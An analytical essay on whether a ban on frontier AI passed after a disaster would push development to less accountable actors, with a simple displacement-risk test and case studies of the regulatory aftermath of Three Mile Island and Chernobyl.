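# Bans after AI disasters and the risk of pushing development to less accountable actors

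## The argument and how to test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies do most of that work, and they are at least partly accountable to outsiders. Researchers probe released models, journalists criticise the companies, people who suffer harm can sue them, and governments can order them to stop.

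If a frontier model caused a serious accident, a government might ban frontier development by law, with no way to get permission. A common objection is that the work would continue in armed forces, secret programmes, other countries, or companies that keep building but release nothing. This is called displacement. Critics fear that the same technology would be developed with fewer people watching, which they consider worse than a ban that some developers evade. Others reply that strong rules made after disasters usually lower later risk, and that too little work is displaced to cancel the gain.

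Spelled out, the objection is a chain of five claims:

1. A disaster creates political pressure.
2. The pressure produces a sweeping ban.
3. The work continues elsewhere.
4. The new setting is less accountable than the old one.
5. Total risk rises.

Each claim depends on the one before it, and any of them can turn out false. If, for illustration, each step is 70% likely once the previous step has happened, the whole chain comes true about 17% of the time. That is a fair way to judge a forecast made today but a poor way to judge a vote on an actual bill, because by then the disaster and the pressure have already happened. The legislator only has to judge whether the work would continue, in worse hands, and in large enough amounts to matter. At 70% a step, all three hold about a third of the time.

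### What disasters do to politics

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected risk on the political agenda. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces this pattern to the nineteenth century, when mining accidents in the United States and Europe led to workplace safety rules and railroad accidents led to mandatory safety equipment. Those laws changed how people dug coal and ran trains without banning either.

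Balleisen's colleague Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, looked at how regulatory policies and institutions change over the longer term after a disaster, leaving aside disaster management and relief. There is little doubt that such change often follows a crisis, and Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, cite a literature on it going back to 1993. The form it takes is much less predictable. *Policy Shock* (2020), by the same group, presents ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, with responses ranging from "cosmetically masking inaction" through transparency rules and reorganised agencies to tighter standards. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, write that between the crisis and the response, agencies, legislative committees, think tanks and commissions look for causes, ask whether better policy would have helped,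 and argue over what changes to make, "if any".

So a sweeping ban is one possible result among several, and overreaction isn't the rule. Some data on the milder results comes from finance. Mahmood (2024) combined a century of US bank balance sheets and share prices with an index of regulation built from old newspaper articles. Investors treated new regulation as bad news, and it cost banks money in the short run, but over the long run it made them safer and more profitable. However, the finding covers bank regulation in general, including rules that no crisis prompted, and those rules left the banks open for business, so it can't show what would happen if a government closed the industry.

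There is also evidence on the other side. Giannetti (2026), writing for a European Central Bank forum, points out that after a financial crisis, politicians and regulators want to be seen acting decisively and may add badly designed rules to the existing ones. But Giannetti criticizes the design of these rules more than their strictness, and a crackdown can look excessive simply because the earlier rules were too lax.

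A disaster may not produce useful pressure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). In the model, a limited disaster, or "warning shot", changes very little by itself. It harms the leading developer and the one behind equally, so the harm doesn't affect either one's choice between leading and following. If developers also rate their own odds above their rivals', the warning shot speeds up the race. Escaping the race takes a shock severe enough that governments impose liability or developers have to share extreme profits. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

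The later steps can fail as well. Frontier training takes enormous amounts of compute (specialised chips and processing time), and the chips come from a narrow supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats this as real leverage for a government that wants to stop the work. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, a leading developer, and writes in a personal capacity.) The new setting also might not be much less accountable than the old one if accountability was low to begin with. Companies that want to run a nuclear plant or a commercial airline have to make a detailed safety case, and Carlsmith observed that, as of March 2026, AI companies had to do vastly less.

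### Four places the work could go

A ban could most directly push AI development to less accountable actors by moving it into the armed forces. Many restrictions could carry a national-security exemption, which would leave out military or intelligence work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects such an exemption to push AI work from the civilian sector into the military one. He suggests this may lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a higher risk of AI-assisted coups, and perhaps less competent work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. However, a military programme might guard its models better than a start-up would.

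A laboratory might hide AI work from its own government, or a government might hide it from its treaty partners. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about laboratories. He argues that most people are deterred when a state bans something and seriously tries to enforce the ban, even though the incentives to cheat would be stronger for AI than for most banned research. He worries more about governments. Large data centres are hard to hide, but research into better algorithms needs far less equipment, and one country can't easily confirm that another has stopped doing it.

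Development can also move abroad. Researchers and money can go to a country with no ban, or researchers can stay at home and rent computers there. The ban's effect includes only the extra work done abroad because of it, so it excludes any model a foreign laboratory would have trained without the ban. Estimating that extra work requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if there had been no ban. People who say "China will just do it" are often talking about work that China would have done anyway.

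The last destination is inside the same company, which responds to pressure by no longer releasing models but goes on training them and using them internally. Bostrom doesn't list this as a danger, and his model supports something close to it. He favours a gap between the date when AGI first becomes technically deployable and the date when someone deploys it at scale, because researchers can then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. He expects the fastest safety progress in the first weeks or months of that gap. But if outsiders have no access during the gap, the company has powerful models that no customer, journalist or regulator has examined. Whether the gap makes the work safer or more dangerous depends largely on who can examine the models.

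### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's paper is mostly about when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He concludes that in many scenarios they should want developers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Near the end he lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He uses "pause" to mean any halt, voluntary or compulsory.

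Three of the fourteen are forms of displacement. In one, AI development moves underground, or to less scrupulous actors and less cooperative states. In another, a national-security exemption militarises it. In the third, an international agreement remains formally in force while some parties cheat in covert programmes, or while accusations of cheating lead to conflict.

Five more problems could arise even if the halt worked. The economy could slump and leave people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth. The world would spend longer exposed to dangers, from existing AI or other sources, that better AI might have reduced. Enforcement could require a system of control with totalitarian tendencies. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the halt, causing a sudden jump in AI progress once it ends (an "overhang"). A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban.

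Four of the six risks come from campaigning for a pause, even if no pause happens. If the warnings go unheeded and nothing goes wrong, the people who gave them could lose credibility. Talk of a pause could draw attention to the technology's strategic value and intensify competition between states. Some campaigners could turn to extremism, and attitudes could polarise. AI companies and their allies could unite against the campaign and marginalise safety researchers. The other two risks are a pause that comes too early, which makes people less willing to accept another, and poorly designed regulation that adds paperwork without reducing the real risk.

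Bostrom's list is long, and he gives no probabilities for the items on it. He also allows for benefits, such as more money for safety research as a compromise. An advocate of a halt could fairly object that several items describe failed halts, which are no argument against a successful one. But a legislature acting in the weeks after a disaster has to choose among the halts it can actually bring about.

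Bostrom compares three kinds of halt and thinks the danger varies a good deal between them. In one, the leading developer spends some of its lead on extra precautions. This carries few of the listed risks because it needs no new law and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but it can't last long, since current leads are a few months. In another, a government imposes a moratorium, which can last longer but brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk of militarisation and of staying in place too long. Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials reach on practical grounds is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of mass mobilisation against AI. A ban passed after a disaster would probably be more like the latter.

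Bostrom's remaining case is an international prohibition. If it covered every new frontier system and was effectively verified, it could avoid the militarisation that national exemptions encourage. But it would also stop development everywhere, which would make permanent relinquishment more likely, and it would require an enforcement system with dangers of its own. If enforcement were weak, development would continue only in states that refused to join and signatories that cheated. Bostrom sees more promise in narrower deals, such as one in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

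Nora Belrose made much of this argument in 2023 in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay for an online debate that the blog Astral Codex Ten summarised in *Pause For Thought*. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would spring up inside the pausing countries and train their models on hardware abroad, that the least safety-conscious researchers would leave for laboratories elsewhere, and that governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. She expected legal laboratories to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Progress elsewhere would limit how long the pause could last and put growing pressure on the pausing countries to lift the restrictions all at once. She also thought that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on, so a pause would slow the research it was meant to make time for.

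David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory agency for AI, replied that most treaties do some good even when they miss their exact aim, and cited the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. He came to believe that the two camps differed mainly in their predictions and hardly in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. This affects how much weight to give Belrose's list, since someone who expects AI to be safe by default has little to gain from a halt, however well it works.

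### The case for being able to stop

Carlsmith argues that learning to build each new level of AI safely takes time, and that developers can't be sure of having enough time unless they can slow down. He wants governments and companies to work on what he calls "building the brakes", so that they can restrain development if stronger evidence of danger turns up. He argues that anyone who accepts that the danger is realistic but rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die in the scenarios where only restraint would have helped.

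Carlsmith also disputes the idea that rivals will always race. In his illustrative figures, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival country does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, you have reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so it can easily be rational to hold back as well. A model that compares only leading with following leaves out the option of both going slowly. Once that option is included, the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison. The choice then depends on whether each side believes in the danger and expects the other to wait, and Carlsmith concedes that some actors may rush regardless.

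Carlsmith also concedes that restraint can concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, provoke a backlash and create an overhang. He prefers a system in which a regulator that builds no AI itself approves each next step once developers have shown that it's safe enough, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. This is strict regulation, but unlike a ban, it gives developers a route to permission. Much of his disagreement with critics of bans is therefore about other countries, where no neutral regulator exists.

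Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all, possibly without noticing, as AI hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Barnett advises preserving that ability now, while the burden is relatively small. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise warns that early choices have lasting effects and that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not stay open.

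Others argue for acting early mainly to protect the AI industry. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, where public support and construction fell after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. CNAS fears that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI and let China pull ahead. The full article, in Just Security, proposes government testing of the most advanced models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and response plans agreed with industry in advance. Testing would catch some dangers before they did harm, and incident data would let officials respond to an accident with narrow safeguards instead of what CNAS calls "blanket regulations".

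CNAS offers no evidence for the attractive idea that light oversight is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and the nuclear comparison is about lost reactors, not about work moving to less accountable developers. The point about preparation is more convincing. In 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and security, drew a similar lesson from Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had jumped ahead. It warned that after the next such jump, unprepared officials might be forced either to crack down or to accept the model.

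### A test for any ban

The argument reduces to two quantities. The displaced share, *s*, is the fraction of earlier frontier development that continues after a ban. The risk ratio, *k*, is how risky each unit of that activity is compared with before the ban. If the total risk before the ban is set at 1, the risk that remains is *s* × *k*, and the ban reduces risk only if that product is below 1.

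The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. If 20% of the work continues after a ban at three times the risk per unit of work, total risk is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times its original level, so the ban has cut risk by 40%. If 50% continues at the same multiple, total risk is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times its original level, so the ban has raised risk by 50%.

A ban backfires when *k* is greater than 1/*s*. If half the work continues, that half must become more than twice as dangerous for the ban to backfire. If a fifth continues, that fifth must become more than five times as dangerous, and if a twentieth continues, more than twenty times. Descriptions of how reckless a secret programme would be therefore don't settle much without an estimate of its size.

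If work moves to several destinations, the total is the sum of each destination's share multiplied by its risk ratio. For example, if 10% moves to the military at four times the risk and 10% moves abroad at twice the risk, the total is 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6 again. The total also includes the risk from any new programme a foreign government starts because of the ban.

But beating no action at all is a low bar. Suppose that a government chooses strict regulation instead. Some developers still leave, but fewer, because they can stay and work legally. Say 5% of the work goes elsewhere at three times the risk, and the 95% that stays becomes 60% safer:

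(0.05 × 3) + (0.95 × 0.4) = 0.15 + 0.38 = 0.53

That is lower than the 0.6 that remains under the ban with 20% displacement. So a ban can reduce risk and still be an overcorrection, meaning a restriction that does more harm than a milder measure available at the time would have done.

Regulation's margin over the ban is thin, however. If the rules make the remaining work only 50% safer, regulation leaves about 0.63 and the ban does better. The ban also does better than the original 0.53 if it can hold displacement below about 18%. Strict regulation is better only if regulators know what to require. Bostrom writes that letting developers proceed once they meet safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

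### Where the test breaks

Multiplying *s* by *k* assumes that risk falls in proportion to activity. That works reasonably well for reactors or laboratories, where each site adds its own chance of a limited accident, but it may not work for AI. If a single project is enough to cause a catastrophe, shutting down nine projects out of ten doesn't remove 90% of the risk, and may only change who causes the catastrophe and when.

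To give a rough idea of the delay, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. If the leading developer stops and an outlaw project continues with a tenth of the leader's compute, the outlaw needs a little over three halvings, or a bit more than two years, to reach the point where the leader stopped. With a hundredth of the compute, it needs about four and a half years. The estimate is loose (the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months), and progress would probably slow if fewer people had chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research. On these figures, a ban that eliminated 99% of the compute would have delayed the outlaw by a few years, but it would have counted as a near-total success on the simple test unless *k* was enormous.

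Those years could be very valuable, and the test leaves them out as well. Carlsmith puts people's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and humanity's risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at around 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, he calculates that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of delay lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds that easy to believe for a few years of delay, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and puts their background risk at 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Bostrom favors shorter delays, usually of months or a few years, that begin once there is an AGI-level system to test. The timing of a ban passed after a disaster would depend on the disaster, which could happen well before such a system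 exists.

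## Three Mile Island: strict regulation without a ban

Three Mile Island is one of the two accidents behind CNAS's fear that a disaster could stall AI the way disasters stalled nuclear power. The US government responded to the accident with much stricter rules but didn't ban reactors, so the case gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of this milder response.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out of the Unit 2 reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the control panel was confusing, and the operators didn't realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

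The containment building held, and very little radiation escaped. The reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine, and less than 20 curies got out, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). The book is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history of its work licensing and inspecting reactors. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. Thousands of them left as headlines warned that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, though there was too little oxygen for that to happen. Over the next two decades, researchers found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident.

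President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. It told the industry to change its attitude to safety and police itself. It also wanted the NRC to set strict standards and to be led by a single administrator instead of a group of commissioners. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that the commission called for a delay in new operating licences. But the commission didn't ask for a moratorium, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader noted how relieved the industry was.

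The public mood was similar. In one survey, opponents of new reactors outnumbered supporters for the first time, but polls showed people didn't want to close the existing plants. The disaster created plenty of pressure, but the second step in the five-step argument about bans did not follow.

### What the NRC changed

The NRC first imposed a short moratorium on operating licences for reactors that were nearing completion. It ended in February 1980 for fuel loading and low-power tests, and the first full-power licence followed that August, 17 months after the accident. Over the next nine years the NRC licensed more than 40 other reactors at full power. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island could not restart until 1985.

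The NRC wrote its TMI Action Plan, which focused on human error. Operators faced stricter training, testing and licensing, and companies had to redesign control rooms so that operators could understand the instruments in an emergency. The NRC stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every site. It also began studying small failures that could grow into large ones, because earlier safety work had focused on the sudden break of a big pipe.

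Malfunctions similar to the one at Three Mile Island had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the rest of the industry. The NRC also set up an office to do that.

US nuclear companies greatly expanded their training. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that they had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. The number of training staff grew eightfold in a decade, while the number of operating plants grew by 66%.

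One of the new rules required each plant to have an evacuation plan for everyone within 10 miles, but the NRC couldn't force state governments to cooperate. New York and Massachusetts used this to try to keep the Shoreham and Seabrook plants from opening. A safety rule that allows a project to go ahead if it meets certain conditions can become something like a local ban if meeting them requires help from another authority and that authority refuses.

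### The industry's own inspectors

In December 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO three decades later as a possible model for the oil industry. By then, a team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. Some were permanent INPO staff and others were on loan from the industry, but those on loan couldn't come from the company under inspection. A full inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site.

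INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president privately read out every grade to the chief executives, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown. The companies' mutual insurer could see the grades too, and charged lower premiums for the better plants. The insurer would probably have considered dropping a company that left INPO, though none ever had.

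Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to peer pressure, through the involvement of chief executives and tough private reviews, rather than to federal authority or penalties. The case that made INPO's reputation suggests that it also needed the government. From 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, but the plant shut only after the NRC ordered it to. INPO then criticized the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The oil-spill commission concluded that self-policing can usefully supplement government regulation but can't replace it.

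### The safety record

The most common measure of reactor safety is the number of automatic emergency shutdowns, known as scrams. A scram drives the control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction. It puts heavy stress on the equipment and relies on safety systems that can themselves fail, so frequent scrams are a bad sign. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) cites figures for scrams per plant from the National Research Council.

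Later figures come from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, which also covers "significant events", such as degraded safety equipment or a shutdown with complications. Poberejsky and Gex give the capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of the maximum possible.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per plant | 7.4 (1980) | 1.6 (1990) | Rust and Rothwell |
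| Unplanned scrams, all plants | over 500 (1985) | about 50 (2007) | NRC |
| Significant events per plant | almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) | NRC |
| Average capacity factor | about 60% (until 1985) | 90% (2000) | Poberejsky and Gex |

These are big improvements, and the plants produced more electricity as they became more reliable. However, the scram and event figures all start after the accident, so they can't show whether safety was improving before it.

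David and colleagues have a proper baseline because they followed 47 plants already in commercial operation by 1976 through to 1991, covering 5,349 periods of running. For each plant, they estimated the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage, adjusting for factors such as time since its last refuelling. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The worst plants improved most. The estimated risk rose at only three plants, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

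Peach Bottom's two reactors showed little of this improvement. In 1986–91 their outage risk was still close to the pre-accident average for all plants, and nearly twice the new average.

Outage risk may also be a poor guide to meltdown risk. Three Mile Island Unit 1, next door to the reactor that melted, had the lowest outage risk of the 47 plants before the accident. Rust and Rothwell add that although forced outages became rarer, they lasted longer, so reactors spent a larger fraction of their time in them.

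There is less evidence on how often a core is likely to melt, which is what people most want to know. In 1986, the NRC put the chance of a severe accident somewhere in the United States at 12% over the next 20 years. With about 100 reactors, that's roughly 1 in 16,000 per reactor per year. This figure excludes some core damage, because the NRC didn't class even Three Mile Island as severe. No severe accident happened in those 20 years, but the NRC's estimate implied an 88% chance of that anyway. The NRC also tracks lesser events that could have led to core damage, and reports that they have become much rarer and less risky. That is encouraging, though the NRC is reporting on its own work.

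### How much of this was regulation?

Every US plant came under the new regime at about the same time, so there are no American reactors outside it to compare them with. Rust and Rothwell point out that technical progress and ordinary experience also made plants more reliable. David and colleagues found that most of the improvement came after 1985, which is equally consistent with gradual learning and with a regulatory programme that took years to install equipment and train people.

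The worst plants improved most, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them probably had bad luck in 1976–79 and would have looked better later anyway. Luck can't explain why the average for all 47 plants fell by half, though.

Financial incentives also mattered. State commissions that set electricity prices became less willing to let companies pass higher costs on to customers, so owners lost more money when a reactor sat idle. Companies also lengthened the planned time between refuellings from 12 months to 18. INPO's insurance discounts were another incentive.

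Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, avoids part of the problem by comparing reactors with each other. Reactors that had gone through a 1% longer review for their operating licence later reported about 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents a month. This held after Benson adjusted for each reactor's design, age and conditions during operation, so general progress across the industry is a less likely explanation. But Benson says this doesn't prove cause and effect. Companies that went through long reviews may have differed in other ways.

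I think regulation caused a good part of the improvement, because so much of it involved things the NRC and INPO were pushing for (training, maintenance and fewer scrams). Nobody has a reliable figure for regulation's share.

Growth in the number of reactors also offset some of the reduction in risk per reactor. If the newer plants performed like the 47 older ones, a 49% cut in risk per plant and a 66% increase in the number of plants would have left total risk only about 15% lower by around 1990. The later falls in scrams and significant events easily outweighed the growth in the number of plants.

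### Costs and cancellations

The new regulations were expensive for the industry. When the accident happened, 94 US reactors were under construction. Companies finished 52 and cancelled 42. Rust and Rothwell estimate that plants already in operation lost over 90% of their expected future profits. By 1990, electricity from a typical nuclear plant cost 4.69 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 2.76 cents from a typical coal plant. Excluding construction costs, nuclear was cheaper, at 1.81 cents against 2.25, so companies had good reason to keep running existing reactors but very little reason to order new ones.

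Watts Bar in Tennessee is an extreme example. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Wins Low-Power License*, construction began in 1973 at a projected cost of $370 million, and the cost had reached $6.8 billion by the time the NRC allowed low-power tests. The owner had considered the plant finished in 1985 but withdrew its licence application after employees raised safety concerns. Some of the delay therefore came from real problems that a laxer regulator might have missed.

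Other projects stopped for different reasons. Power Magazine's *NRC Extends Bellefonte Construction Permit, Issues Conditions for North Anna Restart* attributes the 1988 halt at Bellefonte, in Alabama, to lower demand for power. One of its two reactors was 88% complete, and the owner had spent an estimated $2.5 billion on both.

Critics of the NRC think that its incentives guarantee this kind of expense. In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney argues that the reforms mostly reorganised the agency and did nothing to align its goals with the public's need for cheap, clean electricity at a tolerable risk. This is a fair point about any safety regulator, including a future one for AI, but it doesn't establish how much of the expense was unnecessary.

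### The 2.3 million deaths

Poberejsky and Gex give by far the largest estimate of the harm. They argue that the reaction to the accident led to about 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution between 1979 and 2020, a figure they derive in several steps.

First, they combined data from other countries into a "synthetic" United States whose reactor count had closely matched the real country's up to 1979. The synthetic country kept building reactors, and by 2020 it had nearly 200 more than the real one.

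Before the accident, inventors in the countries Poberejsky and Gex studied received about 250 patents a year for obtaining energy from radioactive sources. The number dropped to around 30 in 1980 and stayed below 50 for two decades. No other branch of nuclear patenting fell like this. Reactors started in years with more of these patents had also been larger, by about 7 megawatts per patent. Poberejsky and Gex extended that relationship forward and concluded that, without the accident, new reactors would have reached about 4,000 megawatts by 2020, compared with about 1,250 for those now under construction.

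Finally, they assumed that all this extra nuclear power would have replaced oil first, then coal, then gas. They converted the avoided carbon dioxide into avoided deaths at roughly 40 deaths per million tonnes, a rate based on figures from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The patent step is the weakest, and almost half the estimated deaths depend on it. Counting only the missing reactors, at their normal size, lowers the estimate from 2.26 million to 1.23 million. Patents collapsed in a single category, but not in the separate categories for reactors and nuclear power plants. Reactors also stopped getting bigger around 1980 across different countries and designs, including in countries that kept building them. Poberejsky and Gex themselves call the causal effect of patents on reactor size incredibly difficult to estimate. They found that patents and reactor size rose together and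 then stopped rising, which could have many causes.

The 1.23 million figure is more plausible, but it still counts every missing reactor as a result of the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident in 1979. In an earlier article on whether Three Mile Island was the main cause of the industry's decline, they report that new orders were already rare by then, and that companies placed the last one in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

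There were good commercial reasons for this. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3%. Power companies usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, making it very expensive to finance plants that take years to build before they earn anything. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Even *Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the industry's World Nuclear Association, attributes the long gap in new construction largely to cheaper gas and earlier building delays.

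Regulation had tightened before the accident as well. Benson found that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before a 1971 court ruling on environmental assessments, and 33 months for applications made after it.

Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge the earlier cancellations but say even more came after the accident. They count 32 reactors that companies abandoned in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. That's good evidence that something got worse around 1979. But high interest rates and spare capacity would also have hurt half-built plants at that time, and Koomey thinks such factors together reduced new orders more than the accident did.

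This is also a problem for the synthetic comparison. It tracks the total number of reactors, which lags years behind orders, so the American programme looks healthy up to 1979 even though companies had almost stopped ordering reactors. Poberejsky and Gex also excluded Belgium, Spain and Sweden because those countries had cut back as well. The remaining countries kept building, which makes the American shortfall look larger.

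The death rate is uncertain as well. Poberejsky and Gex quote a European estimate of about 24,500 deaths per billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal, which would reduce the 1.23 million to around 750,000. If, purely for illustration, the accident and the reaction to it accounted for a tenth of the missing reactors, the toll would still be about 75,000 people, from an accident whose radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. So the 2.3 million figure isn't a credible estimate of what the accident caused, but the worry behind it is credible. The *s* × *k* test would miss these deaths because it counts only the risk from the restricted activity, not the risk from whatever people use instead.

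### Where the work went

None of this evidence shows reactors moving to less accountable operators. Existing plants remained under the NRC, with more inspectors. France, Japan and the Soviet Union continued to build reactors, but Poberejsky and Gex describe them as following their earlier trends, so there is little reason to think this work had moved from the United States. American universities kept awarding about the same number of doctorates in nuclear physics and nuclear engineering through the late 1990s.

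The absence of displacement after Three Mile Island is, however, only weak evidence that strict AI rules would keep developers at home. Nuclear power was never likely to move very far, because a reactor has to be connected to the grid it supplies. An AI company can move more easily, since it can serve American users from a data centre overseas.

Some of the oversight did become less public. INPO shows its plant grades only to the companies and their insurer, which has to visit INPO's office to see them, so people who live near a badly run plant can't look up its grade. When INPO circulates lessons to the rest of the industry, it removes the name of the site. But it does tell the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, and the NRC can still send in its own inspectors and shut the reactor down.

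## Chernobyl: fewer new reactors in democracies

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster was far worse than Three Mile Island and frightened people in many more countries. Afterwards, reactor building nearly stopped in most democracies, and China and Russia now dominate it. If a disaster can push an industry towards less accountable actors, we should see evidence of it in the nuclear industry after Chernobyl.

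On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a reactor's spinning turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps during a power cut. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that was dangerous because the reaction sped up when the cooling water boiled away. The water absorbed neutrons, the particles that drive the reaction. The operators had pulled out almost all the control rods to keep the power up. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went in too slowly, and their graphite ends probably boosted the reaction at first. Explosions blew the reactor apart. It had no proper containment building, partly because one would have doubled the cost.

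Csereklyei (2013) reports in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* that Soviet engineers had known about the problem with the rods since 1983 but hadn't fixed it. A similar accident had allegedly happened near Leningrad in 1975, and the authorities kept it quiet. American regulators also missed warnings before Three Mile Island, but the Soviet public had no way to find out about the flaw or demand a repair.

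The explosion and very high radiation doses killed about 60 people. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites estimates of tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years.

Few governments responded with anything like a ban. Italy closed its four nuclear plants after a 1987 referendum, and Finland put off building new reactors for nearly two decades. Ukraine kept running other reactors at Chernobyl until 2000.

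### Counting the missing reactors

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that Chernobyl led to 389 fewer nuclear plants worldwide over the next 38 years. They used reactor records from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, for the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They classed 15 of these as democracies, using a standard democracy score for 1985. Those 15 had 294 of the world's 363 reactors.

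Makarin and colleagues then compared how fast each country's number of working reactors grew before and after the accident. In democracies, average growth fell by about 0.7 reactors per country per year. In the other 19 countries, it hardly changed. The average fall across all 34 was 0.301, which gives the headline figure:

0.301 reactors × 34 countries × 38 years = 389

The statistical uncertainty is large, ranging from about 70 to about 710 missing reactors. The estimate also depends on the model. When Makarin and colleagues adjusted for national income, the estimated yearly fall increased to 0.683, which would mean 882 missing reactors. When they allowed each country its own long-run trend, it was 0.609, or 787 reactors. In both versions, growth also slowed outside the democracies, by nearly 0.3 reactors per country per year.

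All these figures assume that the earlier expansion would otherwise have continued for 38 more years, which is hard to believe for some countries. By the mid-1980s, France already got 65–70% of its electricity from nuclear power and sometimes had to reduce its reactors' output. The democracies had about 20 reactors each on average, compared with fewer than four in the other countries, so they had more growth to lose and were closer to having all the reactors they needed.

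Demand had also fallen far short of expectations. According to Scientific American, the US government expected in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have generated all the electricity Americans used.

### A slowdown that began before 1986

About 20 new reactors a year came online in the 15 years before Chernobyl. Five years after it, the rate had fallen to four a year. But as in the estimates for Three Mile Island, the number of working reactors lags years behind decisions to build. Most reactors due to open in 1991 would have needed to be under construction by 1986 or soon after.

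Csereklyei studied how much reactor capacity began construction each year in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. Construction starts had already fallen sharply from 1977, but Chernobyl still had a clear worldwide effect. Csereklyei calculates that without the accident, construction would have started on about 82% more capacity each year. The estimated effect shrank by about a third when the model included a general downward trend.

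Even this estimate may be too high. Csereklyei ran more than 30,000 models for each country, varying how long each accident's effect lasted, and kept the one that fitted best. That makes it easier to find an effect. Csereklyei also acknowledges that some of the results are odd.

For the United States, Csereklyei found a large effect from Three Mile Island and none from Chernobyl. American companies had ordered no reactors since 1978, which left little for a second accident to stop. But Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl, while Poberejsky and Gex attribute a shortfall of almost 200 by 2020 to Three Mile Island. The two estimates can't both be right, because they count many of the same missing reactors.

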